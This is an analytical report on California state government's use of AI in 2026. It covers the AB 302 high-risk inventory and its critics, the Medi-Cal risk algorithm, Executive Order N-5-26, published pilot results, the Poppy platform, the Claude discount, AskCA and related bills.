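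CDT's first criterion, whether the features are in use, barely distinguishes the cannabis tool from Finance's. The cannabis tool was still in development, but the statute covers systems at that stage, and Finance did not argue that its own tool was switched off. The tools differ in whom they affect. A finding that a package breaks the rules can hurt the owner of a cannabis business, whereas a bill analysis affects people only if lawmakers act on it when they pass or reject a bill. Neither tool fits one of the six named areas. The cannabis department reported its own category, "business licensee", which CDT mapped to "regulatory compliance". On the last criterion, the cannabis tool classifies an image as a potential violation or not, while Finance's tool helps write a document.

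The result is reasonable under AB 302, which concerns decisions about particular people. It also shows that the law's "high-risk" label does not measure how much damage a mistake could do. A wrong cost estimate for a major bill could affect far more Californians than a wrong judgment about a candy-colored package.

Finance's bill-analysis tool was one of seven systems that six agencies first reported as high-risk and then withdrew. CalMatters counted six systems, apparently because Caltrans withdrew two. CDT agreed with every withdrawal. Finance's tool and the two Caltrans projects, on traffic and road safety, were GenAI pilots. The others were a cybersecurity service at the state's stem cell agency, a California Science Center system whose automated features were off, data analysis at the Department of Rehabilitation, and a funding portal at the Department of Health Care Access and Information.

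Caltrans argued that its tools inform "broad transportation research" and that no individual is materially affected. The second argument is fairly strong, but the first fits poorly with the state's other descriptions of the tools. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom said that the road safety tool had recommended targeted improvements, and Caltrans called both tools production platforms in an award entry published by NASCIO (2026). Engineers use the traffic tool to query 33 billion mobility records in plain English. Caltrans also wrote that this tool does not "substantially assist" human decisions, but the word "substantially" is not in the statute. The lack of an effect on individuals can justify the withdrawals without the claim that the tools do not help anyone make decisions.

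### The argument that disclosure cannot work

In a July 2026 CalMatters commentary, *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail*, researchers Victoria Copeland of UCLA and Stevie Glaberson of Georgetown Law argued that AB 302 had been bound to fail. After the first inventory, they had filed a public records request with CDT for the data behind it. They received one spreadsheet with "no" beside every agency in a column headed "Is ADS used", and they saw no evidence that CDT had inquired further.

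Read literally, those answers would mean that no agency used any automated decision system, high-risk or not. The heading was more likely shorthand, since CDT wrote in the first inventory that it advises agencies on systems at every risk level. Either way, the agencies answered only "no", which gave CDT nothing to check.

Copeland and Glaberson conclude that the law depends wholly on self-reporting, with no way to verify an agency's claims and no penalty for noncompliance. The statute does lack both a verification procedure and a penalty. Their description is slightly too harsh for the second round, when CDT questioned agencies about the systems they had flagged, but it holds for every agency that answered no.

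In the second inventory, CDT says California has a "federated governance model" in which each agency makes its own determinations. The state chose to run the survey this way. AB 302 assigns the "comprehensive inventory" to CDT and does not require CDT to accept whatever agencies report. CDT could have asked the corrections department about COMPAS in 2024 without any change in the law. Some of the failure that Copeland and Glaberson attribute to transparency laws in general therefore came from how CDT carried out AB 302.

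They also name two benefit systems that agencies did not report. One is the Uniformity Assessment System, which they say has led to cuts in home care for disabled Californians. The California Department of Social Services (2009) described it as a guide, in use since 1988, for judging how well a person can manage tasks in 11 areas without help. State law as of 2011, in Justia's *2011 California Code*, turned the rankings into a "functional index score" using a weighted average. The system is a borderline case because its score affects people's care, but a weighted average of human judgments may be closer to a calculator, which AB 302 excludes, than to statistical modeling. The corrections department did list a parole form that combines several ratings in a similar way, although one of its inputs is the CSRA's statistical prediction.

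The other omission, an algorithm built by the Department of Health Care Services (DHCS), is harder to defend. Every month it sorts members of Medi-Cal, the state's health coverage program for people with low incomes, into low, medium-rising and high risk. It consists of ten machine-learning models, according to DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2025). Health plans are to contact people in the high tier first, and because plans have limited capacity, DHCS aimed to keep that tier to about 10 percent of members. In testing, the high tier included only 23 percent of the adults who went on to have one of the outcomes the models predict, such as a serious health event or missed care.

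The Medi-Cal algorithm arguably belongs in the inventory as well. Plans do not have to use the tiers until 1 January 2027, according to DHCS's *About RSST*, but AB 302 covers systems that an agency is still developing. DHCS could reply that a low tier does not deny anyone treatment, and that the algorithm supports the plans' existing tools without replacing them. But COMPAS also helps decide who gets scarce places in programs, and the corrections department listed health care among the areas it affects. DHCS was not hiding the algorithm, since its technical document gives far more detail on accuracy than any entry in CDT's inventory.

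Copeland and Glaberson argue more broadly that disclosure entrenches these systems. They say a transparency law starts by accepting that agencies may use automated systems and then builds an expensive bureaucracy around them, which makes their use seem normal. They point to New York City, where the police department's inspector general and outside groups found that police had used loopholes and vague descriptions to avoid scrutiny under a surveillance disclosure law.

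The California evidence does not show entrenchment. The corrections department was using COMPAS long before AB 302, and state regulations, not the inventory, require it to use both COMPAS and the CSRA. There is also no evidence that disclosure has led an agency to give up a system. CSU dropped its hiring test eight months before the inventory came out, without giving a reason. Disclosure did produce new information about EDD's fraud algorithm, which the agency had refused to discuss. EDD named the vendor and the kinds of data the algorithm uses, including criminal records and the location of claimants' phones.

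That is a real gain, but the inventory gives no new remedy to a person wrongly flagged for fraud. Copeland and Glaberson make a stronger argument when they say that lawmakers should go beyond transparency. A direct limit, such as the one in Senate Bill 1248, which died in the Legislature in May 2026, would still need someone to decide which systems it covered. If agencies decided alone, the limit could miss the same systems that the first inventory did.

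## Statewide tools arrive while questions about the pilots stay open, 2026

In 2026 the administration moved from pilots built for single departments to general assistants that any department could buy. On 30 March, Newsom ordered wider staff access to GenAI. That spring, legislative budget staff were still asking how the first five pilots had turned out. On 29 June, Newsom's office announced a discount on Anthropic's Claude, and two days later CDT opened its own assistant, Poppy, to all departments. In September the state began recruiting residents to test a public tool called AskCA.

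### Executive Order N-5-26

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) begins by giving the Department of General Services and CDT 120 days, until 28 July, to recommend certifications for companies that want state contracts. Companies would use the certifications to explain how they guard against harmful bias in their models, illegal content such as child sexual abuse material, and civil rights violations such as unlawful surveillance. GovOps had the same deadline to recommend ways to avoid contracting with firms that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties.

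Both provisions call only for recommendations, so no vendor has to certify anything until the state adopts them. California State Assembly staff also noted that the order does not affect existing contracts, so vendors from the first pilots keep their current terms.

Another provision requires the state's chief information security officer to review each new federal designation of a company as a supply chain risk. If the officer finds a designation improper, the state will issue guidance so that departments can keep buying from the company. Assembly staff described this as "explicit authority to override federal procurement restrictions", which overstates the provision, because a governor can decline to copy a federal restriction in the state's own purchasing but cannot lift it.

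The order also directed GovOps and its departments to give employees access to vetted GenAI tools, following "procedures specified in the Budget Act of 2025". This suggests lawmakers attached some GenAI conditions to the 2025–26 budget, although the order does not describe them. Unlike the 2023 order, it has no clause directing agencies to engage with the Legislature or with organizations representing state employees. SEIU Local 1000 had complained the year before that notice came too late to matter.

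### The April hearing

The Assembly subcommittee took up the order and the pilots on 28 April as an information item, with no vote. Staff asked for the final outcomes of the first five pilots and the status of the three newer ones. They also asked whether President Trump's opposition to state AI regulation could cost California federal money.

The staff's last question was how CDT would keep the Legislature informed. They wrote that members and staff commonly complained that "we don't know till after the fact", and that learning late made it hard for lawmakers to defend a project or help when something went wrong. Members and staff were still making this complaint two years after the 2024 budget act required monthly briefings. The agenda listed officials from CDT, GovOps and the Department of Finance as speakers, along with an LAO analyst.

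Staff seem to have had little new information when they wrote the agenda. It still described the tax department as "seeking a solution", a year after the governor announced the contract and eight months after agents began using the assistant. Both facts were public, so the administration was not wholly to blame for the outdated description. But the LAO had recommended a report on the first round's outcomes by the end of 2025, and staff probably would not have asked about all five pilots if they had received a satisfactory one.

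### What the state has published about results

The clearest published result comes from the tax call center pilot. Official accounts of the other pilots mostly describe what the tools are for or what they can do.

| Pilot | Latest stage made public | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Tax call center | In use since August 2025 | Saved 1.5 percent of agents' time on calls; could allow over 10,000 more calls a year |
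| Road safety | In use at Caltrans | Recommended targeted improvements |
| Traffic mobility | In use at Caltrans | Lets engineers query 33 billion records in plain English |
| Language access | Vendor test announced in May 2024 | None on the state's projects page |
| Facility inspections | $8 million request in May 2025 | Pilot missing from the state's projects page |
| Housing plans | Completion expected by summer 2025 | Assembly staff still asking about status in April 2026 |
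| Recession forecasts | Completion expected by summer 2025 | Assembly staff still asking about status in April 2026 |
| Bill analysis | Agreement with Authorium in May 2025; completion expected that summer | Assembly staff still asking about status in April 2026 |

The two tax figures are one finding, because the department calculated the extra calls from the time saving. That calculation assumes agents spend all the time they save answering more calls. At the contract's maximum price of $444,600, each additional call would cost about $44. The department also wanted fewer wrong answers, which the time saving does not measure.

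The State of California's *Generative AI projects* page describes the translation work as an investigation into whether GenAI can produce better translations faster. It omits the inspection pilot, even though that pilot led to the largest funding request. The page is undated and may be out of date.

The California Department of Technology gave the expected completion date for the three newer projects when it announced the Authorium agreement. One of the three may have continued under another name. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *Legislative Report* for 2024–25 describes an unfinished project at the housing department that uses AI to tag and summarize progress reports from 539 jurisdictions. This closely matches the housing pilot, but the office does not say they are the same project.

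The same report shows that agencies can publish brief summaries of results. It describes a machine-learning model for detecting benefit-card theft that identified unauthorized transactions with 82 percent accuracy and helped cut the delay in reporting thefts from two months to 72 hours. The office does not explain how it calculated the accuracy. A similar paragraph on each of the first five pilots would still have answered much of the staff's first question.

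Preparatory spending is harder to trace. The office paid a contractor, Nava Technologies, $677,296 that year under an agreement that covers GenAI research and planning, wildfire research, and a redesign of state job postings. The report does not list a separate amount for each.

### Poppy

Poppy gives state employees access to several companies' language models through one site that the California Department of Technology runs. They can use it to draft documents, research policy and answer questions. The department's *Poppy Pilot* describes a free trial from 29 September 2025 to 30 June 2026, with up to 100 users from each state entity. During the pilot, the trade publication StateScoop reported more than 2,600 users in 66 departments.

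The California Department of Technology's (CDT) *Rate Adjustments* (2026) sets the price of Poppy at $8 per user per month, or between $7,500 and $50,000 a month for a department that wants a shared allowance. Departments that exceed their allowance pay the vendor's charge plus 2.79 percent. CDT expects Poppy to cost about $3 million and bring in $1.9 million in 2026–27, then to make a small surplus the following year. Covering the first year's costs at $8 per user per month would take about 31,000 users, roughly twelve times the number of users StateScoop reported.

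The same document states that Poppy "does not require a Budget Change Proposal", the form departments use to request money in the state budget. But the administration had sent the Legislature one on 14 May. That proposal, the California Department of Technology's *Poppy* (2026), requested $1 million from the fund that supports CDT's services to other departments. Staff of the California Assembly Budget Committee (2026) recommended leaving the request open when the subcommittee heard it five days later. The rate document does not mention the request, though it could be accurate if lawmakers rejected the proposal or CDT withdrew it.

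CDT's director and the GovOps secretary had signed the request on 6 February, almost twelve weeks before the April hearing. Poppy does not appear in the GenAI item on that hearing's agenda. Administrations usually hold such requests until the May Revision, and the pilot was public, but the timing gave lawmakers little chance to examine the plan before the statewide launch on 1 July.

CDT also decided that Poppy did not need to go through the full PDL, the approval process that CDT runs for other departments. CDT said Poppy was a moderate risk, was not a standalone project, and fell below the $5 million that CDT can approve on its own authority. But the rate document projects costs of nearly $6.8 million over the first two years. Operating costs may not count toward the limit, and CDT listed the total project cost as "N/A", so outsiders cannot check whether Poppy fell below it. Outsiders do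 know how the state rated Poppy's risk, but not how it rated the tax assistant's.

Under the heading "Outcomes and Accountability", CDT listed benefits such as lower costs, consistent security and better productivity, without giving any measurements from the pilot. CDT knew how many people had signed up, but the request does not show how much time they saved or how often Poppy's answers were wrong.

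The California Department of Technology's *Meet Poppy* says that employees' prompts stay "in the State's hands". The rate document describes a state-managed cloud with controls to "help prevent" employees from entering personal, health or federal tax information. The document does not explain what the companies supplying the models may retain. StateScoop reported that Poppy protects sensitive data by drawing only on official CA.gov websites, but this restriction does not stop an employee from pasting a confidential file into the tool.

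The California Department of Technology (CDT) argued in the budget request that one central platform would prevent inconsistent setups across departments. Two months after Poppy's launch, CDT's *Poppy Dedicated Environments Now Available* (2026) offered departments their own versions, with control over which models and features to use. CDT still provides the service, so the offer only partly departs from its earlier position. However, assurances about the standard version may not apply to every department's version.

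### Claude at half price

Under the June agreement, departments can buy Claude seats at a 50 percent discount. Anthropic also provides free training and technical help, and cities and counties get the same terms. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026), does not give the price in dollars, the number of seats the state expects to buy or the length of the agreement. The governor's office said the purchasing portal has "transparent pricing", so departments may see figures there that the announcement leaves out.

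Maxwell (2026) reported in *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools*, an article for the local news site SFist, that the state had released no estimates of costs or savings. An August release from the Governor of California (2026) described Claude as "available to all state employees", but employees get it only if their department buys them a seat.

Several departments were already using Claude. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) lists finding and fixing security flaws in state software, customer service at the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and internal Medi-Cal administration. The DMV hopes to shorten waiting times, but neither announcement gives a figure for any reduction so far.

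Terms on data are especially important for Medi-Cal work, but the governor's announcement includes none. StateScoop's *California agencies get access to Anthropic’s AI tools at half price* (2026) attributed to the announcement the safeguards that agencies would remain responsible for privacy and accuracy and that the state would evaluate each deployment case by case. Neither safeguard appears in the release as posted, though both would be consistent with the 2024 procurement guidelines, which already make departments responsible for their tools.

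The agreement also fits poorly with Poppy. At Poppy's launch, the California Department of Technology (2026) contrasted it with "AI deployments that rely on a single vendor". Two days earlier, the state had announced a discount on one vendor's product, Claude, to be sold through the department's own portal. The state has reasons to offer both, since a team that scans code needs more than a general drafting tool. But Poppy needs many more paying users to break even, and every department that chooses Claude instead makes that harder.

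Letting users choose between models gives Poppy a practical advantage. Maxwell noted that in June the federal government had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, then partly restored access for selected organizations. The state uses Claude in the tax call center, Poppy and AskCA, but only Poppy clearly lets its users switch to another company's model.

### AskCA

The March order called for a pilot that would organize government services around events such as losing a home in a disaster or starting a business. The governor introduced the result, AskCA, on 9 September (Governor of California, *Government, made easier. Governor Newsom introduces AskCA, a new AI-powered tool*, 2026). The Office of Data and Innovation built the prototype with Claude and invited adult residents to volunteer as testers.

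The state had already tried AskCA with more than 140 wildfire survivors and recovery leaders, a dozen job seekers and over 100 general users. These figures don't measure how often the answers were right. U.S. Digital Response, a group that helps governments with technology, designed tests of whether AskCA draws on genuine government sources and answers accurately. Stanford's RegLab is also helping to evaluate it. Publishing their findings before a full launch would give the public better evidence than the state offered for Poppy.

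AskCA answers residents directly, while the tax assistant drafts replies for a trained agent. Accuracy therefore matters more for AskCA, and the notice rules in Senate Bill 896 apply to it more clearly.

The Department of Human Resources planned to use the same technology starting 30 September to match people's skills to state jobs. If the feature only suggests vacancies to job seekers, it probably falls outside AB 302, because the state is not making a decision about anyone. If hiring managers used the matches to rank applicants, the feature would affect employment, one of the areas named in the law.

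### General tools and the high-risk inventory

The June CalMatters story, as reprinted by KPBS, noted that the high-risk inventory leaves out Poppy and other GenAI projects, including one for state employees who work on homelessness. AB 302 probably does not require the state to list these tools if they only draft text or find information.

With a general assistant, though, the answer can change from user to user. CalMatters reports that employees can use Poppy to build custom AI tools, much like the chatbot in California State University's abandoned hiring test. A manager could set up a similar one without buying anything new, and the department's chief information officer might not know about it when CDT's next survey arrives. CDT plans to monitor usage and support periodic reviews of how departments use Poppy, so it could check their survey answers against its own records.

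### Two bills

Senate Bill 1248 would have barred state employees from using an automated decision system as the sole basis for a decision. It died in the appropriations process in May 2026. Legislators use that process to weigh a bill's cost, so its failure does not show that most of them opposed the idea.

The bill might have changed little for most systems in the inventory, because agencies describe them as aids to human judgment. The corrections department's CSRA score comes closest to the practice the bill targeted, because the highest score alone keeps a person out of reentry programs.

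Assembly Bill 2412, by Assemblymember Tri Ta, would extend SB 896's disclaimers from direct messages about services to all public-facing communications, such as press releases, social media posts and public health messages (Zohar, 2026). Ta argued that government messages carry authority and that hidden use of AI damages public confidence. The privacy committee had approved the bill 15–0 before the appropriations hearing on 22 April. In *AB 2412*, an analysis for the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Zohar expected the cost to be minor because agencies could mostly comply by changing settings in existing systems.

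The bill would bring the statute closer to the broader disclaimer rule in the State Administrative Manual. It would leave unclear whether the statute covers the tax call center, because Zohar's examples are all material that an agency publishes, not employees speaking to callers.
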